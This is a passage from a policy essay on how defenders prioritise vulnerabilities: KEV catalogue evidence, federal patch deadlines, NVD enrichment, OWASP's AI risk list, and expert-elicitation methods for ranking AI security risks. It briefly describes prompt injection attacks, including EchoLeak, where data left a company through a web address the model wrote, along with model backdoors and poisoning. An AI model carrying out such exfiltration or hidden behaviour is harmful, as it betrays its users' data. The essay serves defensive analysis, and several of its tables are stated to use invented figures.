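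Old versions of open-source software need separate treatment, because many organisations still run versions that the maintainers no longer support, and some write their own patches. The specialists who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive suggested that Gold Eagle could tell others about these patches. This would take much less work than writing new ones, though someone would have to check that each patch was safe.

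### When a patch breaks something

In November 2026, organisations suffered outages linked to hurried patching. A patch changes working software, so it can break a payment system or a hospital's records system. The outages are good evidence that patching quickly can do harm, but they don't prove that the organisations should have waited, because nobody can see any attacks that the quick patches prevented.

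An organisation can compare the risk of installing an untested patch with the risk of waiting to test it. Suppose a new patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, and three days of testing would reduce this to 0.5%. Testing saves 1.5% of $500,000, or $7,500. If attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of using the flaw to do $2 million of damage, three days' delay costs about $6,000, so the organisation should test first. If attackers start to use the flaw widely and the daily chance rises to 1%, the delay costs about $59,000 and the organisation should install the patch at once.

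The large number of patches makes outages more likely even if each patch is very reliable. If a company needed all 622 of Microsoft's fixes, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one failure would be about 46%. A company that treats every fix as an emergency accepts that risk every month, but a company that tests all the fixes before installing them may leave a dangerous flaw open while it works through fixes for trivial flaws.

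A national clearinghouse can make a faulty patch more harmful by getting everybody to install it at once. If 1,000 hospitals install it on the same morning, none of them can send patients to a neighbour whose computers still work. If 50 hospitals install it first and the other 950 wait two days, the 950 can avoid any fault that appears in that time, but they stay exposed to attackers for longer. The delay is worth that risk for most flaws, but not for one that attackers are using against hospitals that week.

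Gold Eagle's advice would therefore be more useful if it gave each patch a deadline and stated how much testing the deadline allows. The deadline could differ between organisations, since a hospital can tolerate less downtime than a library but may be a more attractive target. Some operators run custom industrial systems that they can't patch safely. For them, the advice would have to cover other protections, such as disconnecting the vulnerable machine from the internet until the next planned shutdown.

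## Does a shared list change what defenders fix?

Gold Eagle is too new to show whether its advice speeds up repairs. CISA's KEV catalogue dates from November 2021, so researchers have had time to measure how quickly defenders repair the flaws it lists. A good list could make a big difference, because most companies can repair only a small share of their open flaws at a time. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which on average could repair only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. If a company working at that rate chose flaws at random, each flaw would have a 60% chance of still being open after three months.

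### How much faster are the repairs?

Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used the security company Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations to compare repair times for listed and unlisted flaws. The median was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones. Both medians account for flaws that were still open when the study ended. But Bitsight scans from outside, so it mostly detects internet-facing systems, and the study covered only about a fifth of the catalogue.

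In 2023 CISA reported a much smaller gap, with listed flaws fixed an average of nine days faster than unlisted ones, or 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. CISA compared mean repair times, which normally include only completed repairs, so a flaw that stays open for years may not be counted. That could explain much of the difference between CISA's 36 days and Edwards' 447, though the two studies probably also covered different organisations.

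Data from the security company Qualys show how much the choice of measure matters. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* uses more than a billion records of listed flaws from over 10,000 organisations. Each record is one flaw on one machine:

| Year to October | Records | Still open 28 days after listing | Still open after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 million | 44.6% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 121 million | 34.8% | 7.3% |
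| 2024 | 296 million | 27.0% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527 million | 35.0% | 9.0% |

The median time from detection to repair was nine days in both 2024 and 2025, but that figure covers only completed repairs, and the backlog grew. Qualys attributes the backlog to workload, which is plausible because the number of records rose by 78% in a year while the number of organisations grew only modestly. However, Qualys recommends automating repairs and sells software that does this. Its data cover only listed flaws, so they can't show whether defenders would have repaired the same flaws more slowly without the list.

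### Did the listing cause the difference?

The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* took Edwards' result as evidence that the catalogue was having "a tangibly positive effect". But CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it, and when that happens, the software's maker also sends out warnings, journalists write about the attacks, and customers start asking questions. All of this would speed up repairs even if CISA published nothing.

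Listed flaws also tend to be more severe. In Edwards' sample, nearly 60% of them had a Critical CVSS rating, compared with 30% of unlisted flaws. Among flaws with the same rating, organisations repaired listed ones 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones if they were Critical, 1.8 times as fast if they were High, and at almost the same speed if they were Medium. If listing alone prompted repairs, it should arguably make the most difference for Medium flaws, since their scores give organisations no reason to hurry. Perhaps many organisations sort by severity first and consult the catalogue only for the most severe flaws.

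Faster repairs can easily be credited to a list when they have another cause. CISA's catalogue labels flaws that criminals have used in ransomware attacks, and Edwards found that organisations repaired these about 2.5 times as fast as the other flaws listed. But CISA made the label public only in October 2023, so for much of the period studied, organisations couldn't have been responding to it. They were probably reacting to the attacks themselves or to news about them.

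Comparing federal agencies with other organisations avoids some of these problems. Everyone can see the same catalogue and read the same news, but only civilian federal agencies have to meet CISA's deadlines. Edwards reports that these agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws on time than other organisations in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points more. For Critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met the deadline 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%.

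CISA's own figures also suggest that deadlines help. By 2023, the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service. Both groups had the list and help from CISA, but only the agencies had deadlines. However, the agencies may have started from a worse position or improved their security in other ways at the same time.

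A better study would also check how quickly both groups repair similar flaws that aren't listed. Here is an invented set of results, showing the share of flaws repaired within three weeks:

| | Listed flaws | Similar unlisted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 55% | 35% |
| Private firms | 40% | 30% |

The agencies are 15 points ahead on listed flaws but also five points ahead on flaws without a deadline, so the deadlines would account for about ten points. This assumes that nothing else, such as more frequent attacks by spies, makes agencies unusually quick to repair listed flaws.

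Researchers could isolate the effect of listing by following a flaw on the same machines and comparing the daily repair rate just before and just after CISA lists it. They would then subtract any change in the rate for a similar flaw that attackers had started using at the same time but CISA hadn't listed. Such flaws exist, because CISA chooses entries with federal agencies' needs in mind and other bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, keep their own catalogues.

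It is hard to know when attacks began. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) collects public evidence of when attackers first used each flaw. Of its 3,756 dates, 2,401 are the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 are first detections by decoy systems or by servers that capture attackers' traffic, and these miss attacks elsewhere. A researcher who used the catalogue dates would be assuming that the attack and the listing happened at the same time, and so could not separate their effects.

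CISA could instead run an experiment by giving extra help, such as a phone call, to a random half of the organisations that use its scanning service. It would publish every listing as usual, because delaying warnings about real attacks for the sake of research would be wrong. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of the extra help rather than of the list. That result could still be useful, because a town's water utility may need a phone call more than another catalogue entry.

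Publicising flaws also carries risks. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) points out that compulsory disclosure may reduce attacks if most users install the updates but increase them if most don't. KEV is safer than most lists because attackers already know about the flaws it includes, though a listing could still alert other criminals.

On this evidence, the catalogue probably speeds up repairs where organisations have to act on it, but by much less than the headline ratio of 3.5. There is a weaker case that it changes much where it is only advice. That matters for AI security because OWASP, CoSAI and Gold Eagle can only give advice.

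### The federal deadlines that apply now

CISA has changed the rules since these studies. Under its 2021 directive, listing alone triggered a deadline, which from 2022 was usually three weeks. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline. In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced that directive with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which makes listing one of four factors. The others are whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total or partial control of the system.

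Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains the new deadlines, which include these:

| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| Three days, plus a search for signs of a break-in | A listed flaw on an exposed system that gives total control and that attackers can exploit automatically |
| Three days | The same flaw before CISA lists it |
| 14 days | A listed flaw on an internal system that gives partial control and that attackers can't exploit automatically |
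| 60 days | An unlisted flaw on an internal system that gives partial control but that attackers can exploit automatically |
| The next major upgrade | An unlisted flaw on an internal system that gives partial control and that attackers can't exploit automatically |

Listing therefore makes the most difference to flaws that otherwise look harmless. It would cut the wait in the last row from months or years to 14 days. In the second row, the deadline would stay at three days and listing would add only the search. In CISA's initial analysis at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

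Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines in full. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow. The warning is fair, given how often agencies missed the old one-week deadline in Edwards' data. Wiley also points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch.

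The new rules extend to some private companies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, required providers to adopt matching rules by the same date. When a provider repairs a system that federal and private customers share, it protects both, so a hospital could benefit even though the deadline doesn't apply to it.

### How a database affects what scanners find

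KEV can also influence a company that has never consulted it, because it affects which flaws the company's scanner reports. A new CVE entry often contains little more than a description. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies the entry within about an hour. NIST analysts then "enrich" it by adding a severity score, the type of weakness, references and a product statement, which lists the affected products and versions in a format that software can read.

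A scanner can compare those product statements with a company's inventory. If a statement covers versions 2.0 to 2.4 of an image library and the company runs version 2.3, the scanner raises an alert. Without a statement, a scanner that relies on the NVD has nothing to match, so the flaw may never reach the company's repair queue, however severe it is. Large companies can buy better data, but small ones are more likely to depend on the NVD, which is free.

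NIST fell badly behind after a contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024. The US Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that the backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024 but stopped writing product statements that December, partly because they took so long. NIST is now the only federal source of them.

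The inspectors also checked 226 flaws that CISA had listed in KEV before NIST had analysed them. For 34% of them, NIST took longer than one weekday, the inspectors' own standard, to add the data. During that time, a federal agency could have been approaching its repair deadline without the information its scanner needed to find the flaw.

In April NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every entry. It now puts three groups first, according to MeriTalk (2026): flaws in the KEV catalogue (which it aims to process within one business day), flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software designated critical. NIST labels everything else "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule it for immediate enrichment. It also set aside its backlog of entries from before March 2026. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't keep up with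 new submissions.

A KEV listing now brings prompt product data as well as a warning, so it could speed up repairs even at companies that ignore the catalogue. Researchers who compare listed and unlisted flaws after April 2026 will have to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the warning.

The policy could also leave flaws in AI software hard to find. Thousands of small firms might use a small open-source tool that connects agents to calendars, even though the tool isn't critical and no federal agency uses it. NIST would then not enrich a flaw in it until CISA listed the flaw, which happens only after someone has been attacked. NIST says its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and lets people request enrichment by email. But people can only ask about flaws they already know of, and the main purpose of the product data is to alert people who don't know about them.

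NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when an entry already has one, but this is a smaller loss. When pairs of the inspectors' own specialists scored 69 flaws independently, they gave identical answers for only eight. NIST officials worried that submitters' scores might be biased, but gave the inspectors no evidence. For EchoLeak, the maker's score was higher than the NVD's. If analysts have time for only one job, a product statement with no free federal substitute is more useful than a second opinion on severity.

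In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database. The request covered seven areas, from the use of AI in managing vulnerabilities to data standards, MeriTalk reported. NIST asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an environment driven by AI, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). Comments closed on 13 October. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing flaws, and called for structural changes to the wider CVE system.

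Product names work especially poorly for AI systems. A version number can show whether a company runs a flawed image library, but not whether its email assistant is open to prompt injection. That depends on the model, instructions, connected tools and permissions, any of which the company can change without installing a new version.

### Where OWASP's AI list ends up

No scanner can detect a category such as excessive agency by checking a version number, so OWASP's list influences companies in other ways. Test tools can use its categories, and one open dataset already maps probes from the scanner garak to them. A company can then report its assistant's results for each category, and a buyer can ask for them. Contracts and security questionnaires already refer to entries by number.

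Auditors can look up the risks on OWASP's list that match a framework they already use, without adopting the list as a separate standard. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP's project, reports that the 2026 edition links its ten risks to nine other security frameworks and classifications. OWASP has also published a "crosswalk" that connects its guidance to established security, risk and compliance frameworks.

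The list also helps companies sell AI security products. OWASP runs a directory of these products, sorted into generative AI, agents, and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Its announcement of the 2026 edition includes endorsements from several sponsors and supporters, including the head of Evoke Security, a new sponsor, who called OWASP "the first stop" for teams working on agent security. Sponsorship pays for free guidance, and sellers can help spread it. But a product that covers all ten categories may still do little about any of them.

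An organisation can easily adopt the list without becoming safer. Suppose a buyer asks a supplier whether it tests its assistant against the OWASP Top 10. The supplier tries one well-known malicious prompt, which the model refuses, and runs one simple check for each of the other nine risks. It can truthfully answer yes, and an auditor may record that both companies use the list, but the assistant still has access to every customer's files. A competitor that doesn't use the list but limits its assistant to one customer's files at a time would be the safer choice.

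OWASP's own evidence is all about adoption. Its counts of downloads and LinkedIn members show that many people are interested in the list. Its announcement gives no evidence that their systems have fewer flaws or that they fix flaws faster, so the list's effect on security is still unproven.

Such evidence is harder to collect for AI risks than for KEV flaws. A KEV flaw has a listing date and a remedy, and a scan can often show when it has been fixed. Excessive agency has no patch, and a company may fix it in one agent while introducing it in another. But the 2026 edition moved excessive agency from sixth place to third, and researchers with access to many companies' settings could still measure the share of agents with permissions they don't need before and after that edition came out.

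A fall in that share wouldn't be enough to show that OWASP's list caused it. Excessive agency rose in the vote largely because practitioners had become more worried about it, and the same worry could have led companies to restrict their agents without the list. Researchers would need to compare companies that follow the list with similar ones that don't. They could also ask companies to show which changes they made because of the new ranking, though people tend to give answers that make them look organised.

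### What happens to everything else?

A company with a fixed number of engineers can't speed up one repair without delaying another. This is usually a good trade for flaws listed in KEV. CISA has said that attackers were using fewer than 4% of known flaws, so a listed flaw is far more likely to matter than the one whose repair is delayed. The trade is worse when a list leaves out a risk for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is.

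Flaws in AI models are the clearest example of what a shared list can leave out. A flaw needs a CVE identifier to enter KEV, and CISA publishes the facts behind most of its new deadlines only for flaws that have one. Suppose a federal agency builds its own chatbot, and users can get it to reveal private records by phrasing a question cleverly. That flaw has no obvious place in the deadline table, while a minor flaw in the agency's calendar software has one. This gap follows from the rules, but it is conjecture that agencies repair their chatbots more slowly because of it. That would be hard to check because flaws without identifiers are difficult to count.

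Hidden data poisoning and the theft of model weights leave few public records. A developer may never discover a backdoor, and a thief who copies a model has good reason to keep quiet. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) warns that KEV may miss targeted attacks because it covers only publicly confirmed exploitation. A foreign government's attempt to steal weights would probably be one. A vote can make up for missing records. OWASP's voters helped keep poisoning in fifth place, although few companies could say whether it had happened to them.

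OWASP's list now puts model theft under unbounded consumption, so a reader could go through all ten headings without thinking about stolen weights. This does most readers no harm, because they rent their models and have no secret weights to protect. The few developers with secret weights can turn to CoSAI and the Frontier Model Forum, which both cover theft. It is conjecture that these lists cause anyone to neglect poisoning or theft. Both are hard to detect, which could explain any neglect just as well.

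A risk can also lose attention by dropping in rank while staying on the list. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in OWASP's latest edition. A team that covers only the top five would have included it last year and would drop it now, although it can do as much damage as before. There is no direct evidence that teams are doing this, but the EchoLeak attack shows why it would be a mistake. The data left the company in a web address that the model wrote, so a strict check on the model's output could have stopped the leak even after the prompt injection succeeded.

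Checking output is also a fairly ordinary programming job, while nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection reliably, so an hour spent on the tenth risk could do more good than an hour spent on the first. If output problems have become rarer because developers check for them, as OWASP's defence effect would suggest, the problems could return if teams stop checking because of the low rank.

Attackers might also respond to a list by turning to flaws that aren't on it, since in theory each repair of a listed flaw makes unlisted ones relatively more attractive. Qualys studied 52 listed flaws with full attack histories and found that attackers had used half of them before the flaws became public. That fits the theory, but attackers had good reason to prefer secret flaws long before KEV existed. Qualys also warns that these 52 may be unusually prominent cases.

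Other evidence suggests that attackers have little need to switch to unlisted flaws. In the latest year of Qualys' data, about 47 million records of listed flaws were still open a year after listing, and Qualys says that attackers "repeat what works". A large shift towards unlisted flaws is therefore conjecture for now, and it becomes more likely only if defenders get much better at repairing the listed ones. Decoy systems could help test for a shift by recording whether attacks on similar unlisted flaws rise in the weeks after a listing.

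The people who publish these lists answer complaints about neglect by saying that a list only tells defenders where to begin. CISA calls the use of KEV "a starting point, not a finish line". The security company runZero similarly describes the catalogue as a tool for setting priorities, not a full inventory of the flaws attackers use. This is a good defence of the list itself, because no short list could cover everything, and one that tried would not help a team with time for ten repairs.

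Many teams never get past the start of a shared list. Organisations fully repaired only about a quarter of KEV flaws in 2025, so if they are told to move on to other risks once they finish, many will never do so. CISA's new directive deals with this more openly than the old one did, by stating which flaws can wait for the next upgrade and shortening the deadline if attackers start to use them. OWASP's list has no equivalent, so a team with time for only three of its ten risks has to work out for itself whether the other seven can safely wait.

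## How could a community reach an agreement that holds up?

Many teams only get through the first few items on a shared list, so groups should use a careful method to choose them. Researchers in forecasting, conservation and medicine have studied how groups can set priorities. The Delphi method limits the influence of senior or forceful members, the IDEA protocol gets numerical estimates from experts, and the James Lind Alliance gives patients a say in what researchers study.

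### Anonymous rounds

Three researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for questions without quantitative data, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. Each panel member privately gives an opinion and their reasons. A moderator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the members can then change their answers. The process repeats until the members agree or reach a stopping point set in advance.

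The review *Making better decisions in groups* reports that Delphi has led to better decisions than unconstrained discussion on various tasks. One likely reason is that people can change their minds without losing face. Critics say the method pushes people into agreement, and researchers use many tests for whether a panel has agreed, as *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation* notes.

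Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used Delphi to compare 24 AI risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 of the experts completed. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable. These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments carried on as they were:

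| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
| Races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |

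The five averages are within 0.05 points of one another, so their order means little. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, their estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and to 7% for races.

The same panel produced a different order when asked which three risks concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that question but twentieth on severity, and false information dropped out of the top five. This may be partly because experts rated severity only in their own fields but could choose any of the 24 risks as a top concern. A group that asks only one of these questions could easily mistake the answer for a general ranking.

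The study can't replace OWASP's list. It treats attacks on AI systems as one of 24 risks, so it doesn't compare prompt injection with poisoning. Its probabilities are also rough. Saeri and colleagues found them consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, so a 10% estimate in the study could be close to 1% on a platform. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also worry about it more than other experts do.

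### Getting usable numbers

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for medical trials. Each expert studies the evidence and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in that range. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses why they differ. Each expert answers again in private, and an analyst combines the second answers, often by averaging them. The experts don't have to agree or even change their estimates, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains.

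Suppose two experts estimate how many of 100 companies with email assistants will lose confidential data to prompt injection next year. One says 3 and the other says 40. When they discuss their estimates, they find that the second expert counted every attack that made an assistant misbehave, even if no data got out. She lowers her estimate to 8, and the first expert raises his to 5 after hearing about unreported cases. The average falls from 21.5 to 6.5, mainly because the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding about what to count, which a vote wouldn't have revealed.

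Some evidence suggests that IDEA produces accurate estimates. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that it performed well against prediction markets in early studies. Researchers who helped develop it write in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that it has helped people predict which research findings will replicate. Researchers can check those predictions by repeating the experiments, but they may never learn how many models contain hidden backdoors. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that elicited beliefs may be inaccurate and that researchers often can't check them until they have data.

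An AI security panel could partly get round this by including questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as how many flaws in AI products CISA will add to its KEV catalogue. The organisers could then give more weight to members who predicted well. They shouldn't simply favour the most eminent members, since Jiang and colleagues cite research in which publication records and years of experience were poor predictors of accuracy.

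IDEA also requires a lot of work from experts. In the study described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single model of ransomware attacks required 50 sets of estimates from each of nine cybersecurity experts. A group would therefore do better to use IDEA only for the few quantities that could change its ranking.

### Agreeing with the people affected

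The James Lind Alliance is a British non-profit initiative that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose questions for medical research. Researchers and funders usually make these choices, which can differ markedly from what patients and the professionals who treat them want to know, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, list eight steps for each partnership:

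1. Form a steering group that includes patients, carers and clinicians.
2. Run a survey to collect unanswered questions.
3. Sort the answers into a longlist of 40 to 70 questions.
4. Run a second survey to cut the list to between 20 and 30, and check that research hasn't already answered them.
5. Hold a workshop to choose the top ten.
6. Publish the top ten and the shortlist.
7. Work with funders and researchers to get the questions studied.
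8. Monitor what happens.

Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 of these partnerships. The partnerships often led to new studies, but publishing a list of priorities was rarely enough. Somebody had to turn broad topics into research questions and find a suitable funder for each. "We underestimated the work that's required," said one charity's partnership leader. Priorities seemed more likely to lead to studies when the partners had committed to this later work. But nobody had formally counted how many top-ten questions received funding.

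A fair process also doesn't guarantee that opponents will accept the result. The partnership on chronic Lyme disease, whose cause and treatment are disputed, couldn't recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group. Seven years later, no research in the UK had addressed the partnership's priorities.

A network of researchers in children's emergency medicine in the UK and Ireland had more success with a list it made in 2015 using a form of Delphi. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that studies at several hospitals have since addressed most of those priorities. The network could organise the studies itself, which probably helped a great deal. Its members didn't include patients or families, and may have chosen questions they already wanted to study. This suggests that OWASP's list would have more effect if the people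 who could act on each risk helped to choose the risks, but that they shouldn't choose alone.

### Important or easy?

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, shows how much a ranking can depend on whether it accounts for the effort each project needs. The security company Irregular and RAND led the work. After interviews with senior experts, 14 people at a workshop scored possible projects for importance, and seven others judged their difficulty. The organisers then calculated each project's cost-effectiveness from its importance, the effort it needs and how much work others are already doing on it.

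Only two projects, better sharing of incident information and a way to manage the risks of AI agents, rank in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems came first for importance, and a public collection of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. A government might reasonably start with the strategy, and a small charity with the collection.

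In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) multiplied importance by tractability, which they defined as whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 research areas, and 53 did so. Eight areas, including access control and supply-chain integrity, were rated important but not tractable at that scale. A funder with $100 million might rank those areas much higher.

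Few people rated each area. The top-ranked area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the three who rated its importance had answered 3 instead of 5, its score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have dropped out of the top five. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

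### Six organisations and five risks

In this example, which uses invented figures, a model developer, a cloud provider, a bank, a hospital, a small software firm and a consumer group want to rank five risks. Each privately rates every risk from 1 to 5 on likelihood, harm, spread to other organisations and ease of repair. A higher rating on any of these is a stronger reason to tackle that risk first.

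In the first round, the developer and the cloud provider give the theft of model weights a 5 for harm, the consumer group gives it a 4, the bank a 2, and the hospital and the software firm a 1. The median is 3. In the discussion, the last three explain that they have no secret weights to lose, so they had rated the harm to themselves. The group agrees to rate the harm to everyone affected, and in the second round the median rises to 5. These are the second-round medians:

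| Risk | Likelihood | Harm | Spread | Ease of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Data leaks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Theft of model weights | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Data poisoning | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |

The group uses medians so that no member can move a result far by exaggerating. It then adds up each row, first with equal weights and then with one criterion counting three times. This gives five rankings:

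| Risk | Equal weights | Likelihood × 3 | Harm × 3 | Spread × 3 | Ease × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Data leaks | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Theft of model weights | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Excessive agency always comes first or second, and prompt injection is always in the top three. The six organisations can agree to work on both even if they don't agree on the weights. They shouldn't argue about which of the two comes first, because with equal weights the totals are 15 and 14.5, so close that one organisation could create a tie by raising one rating.

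Data leaks and theft of model weights can each rank anywhere from second to fifth. If the bank puts leaks second because they are easy to fix, and the developer puts theft second because it would do so much harm, better attack statistics may not resolve the disagreement. The group would have to decide whether harm or ease of repair matters more. It could publish excessive agency and prompt injection as joint priorities, and list the other three with the criteria weights that would move each one up.

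The discussion mattered as much as the weights given to the criteria. With its first-round harm rating of 3, theft of model weights would have come last even if harm had counted three times.

Like a risk matrix, a five-point scale can put a smaller risk above a larger one. If a theft would cost $5 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected yearly loss is $50 million. If a typical leak would cost $20 million and has a 50% chance, the expected loss is $10 million. Yet theft ranks below leaks in three of the five columns. The group could use IDEA to estimate these probabilities and losses directly, at least where the estimates might change the order.

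### Rules to settle before the ratings

The group should first decide whose losses count and what to treat as a single risk, since splitting or merging categories can change which risk ranks first. Broad categories save time but make the result harder to act on. For example, Saeri and colleagues' category "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons and one person misusing an ordinary AI tool, which need different defences. They chose broad categories because finer ones would have overburdened the experts.

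Different people should also answer the questions of fact and the questions of value. Security specialists are well placed to estimate how often prompt injection succeeds, but they have no special authority to decide how much a leaked medical record matters compared with a stolen dollar. Customers and small businesses should help decide that. Saeri and colleagues found that their panel's disagreements about who is vulnerable were largely factual, while those about who is responsible were largely about values. Using two panels takes longer, and some questions, such as what counts as harm, involve both facts and values.

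An average can hide a serious disagreement. If three organisations put a risk's yearly likelihood at 2% and three put it at 40%, the average is 21%, which none of them believes. The group should publish both estimates and the reasons for them. Members may be less frank if competitors can see who gave which rating, so the group could publish the ratings without names and list members' commercial interests separately. An independent auditor could then check whether companies had favoured risks that their own products address.

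Gekker and colleagues set a good example on disclosure. Irregular, which sells red-teaming, helped to design their study and employs three of its authors, two of whom own shares in Irregular. Specifications for red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness in the study. Gekker and colleagues disclose Irregular's interests, and RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers, who had to consider whether the method could favour the companies involved. The James Lind Alliance goes further and bars its partnerships from taking commercial funding. Such a ban would be harder to apply in AI security, where companies hold much of the evidence and pay for much of the work.

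The group could reserve two of the ten places on its priority list for risks that are unlikely but could be ruinous, such as the theft of model weights. Otherwise, these risks will tend to rank below everyday problems whenever likelihood counts for much. However, two more common risks would lose their places, and people may use the reserved ones for far-fetched disasters. To prevent that, the group could require a plausible account of how the harm would happen, an estimate with a range, and a new justification at each review.

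Each priority also needs an owner with a budget and a date for reporting progress. Saeri and colleagues' experts judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. So the people who suffer most from a neglected priority often can't fix it. Finding owners may be difficult. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest and that no single actor can take them all on. An owner might have to coordinate several firms, each of which would gain by leaving the work to the others. If nobody accepts a priority, the group should say so publicly so that readers don't assume someone is working on it.

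Finally, the group should decide in advance which events would justify reopening the list. These might include the first confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, or an independent test in which a new defence stops 95% of prompt injections. Without such rules, members who dislike the result can demand a new vote after every alarming headline, and companies can't plan a year's work. But rules that are too strict would keep the list unchanged even after the facts had changed.

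### A slow list with a fast track

People who work on AI security could object that all this takes too long. Jiang and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare an IDEA study, then two to six weeks to run it. Saeri and colleagues finished their last round in November 2025 and published in June 2026. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview between those dates, so the experts' estimates for cyberattacks were out of date in one important respect when they appeared.

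The group could deal with this by working at two speeds. Once a year, it would rank risk categories by the full process. Companies need that stability to train staff, redesign products and write contracts. Between reviews, a standing panel of perhaps seven people would handle emergencies by answering four questions within 48 hours:

- Is there a confirmed attack, or a demonstration that attackers could easily copy?
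- Could it affect many organisations?
- Would waiting for the next review do serious harm?
- Can the people who receive a warning do something about it now?

If all four answers are yes, the panel would issue an alert that names an owner and a first step. The alert would expire after 30 days unless the full group renewed it. Suppose researchers find that a widely used calendar tool lets strangers take control of AI agents. The panel could tell companies to disconnect the tool that day and ask its maker to fix it. Excessive agency would stay on the yearly list. The panel could have only three alerts at a time, so it would have to drop one before adding a fourth, which should stop it from treating everything as an emergency.

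Language models could save some time by giving estimates in place of human experts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered this because human experts are scarce and expensive. They found it promising that simulated experts' estimates have correlated highly with those of human experts or with known results, and advised using simulated experts within a structured process such as Delphi. But copies of the same model aren't independent experts, and a developer's model may estimate the risks from that developer's products poorly. The human experts on a panel should therefore write down their own estimates before they see the model's.

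The fast track would still miss some of the worst problems. An attack that takes minutes will be over before seven people can meet. A small firm outside the group may not receive the alert. An alert that explains too much may help attackers before defenders can act. Risks that grow gradually, such as companies giving their agents slightly more access every month, may never produce an event that justifies an alert.

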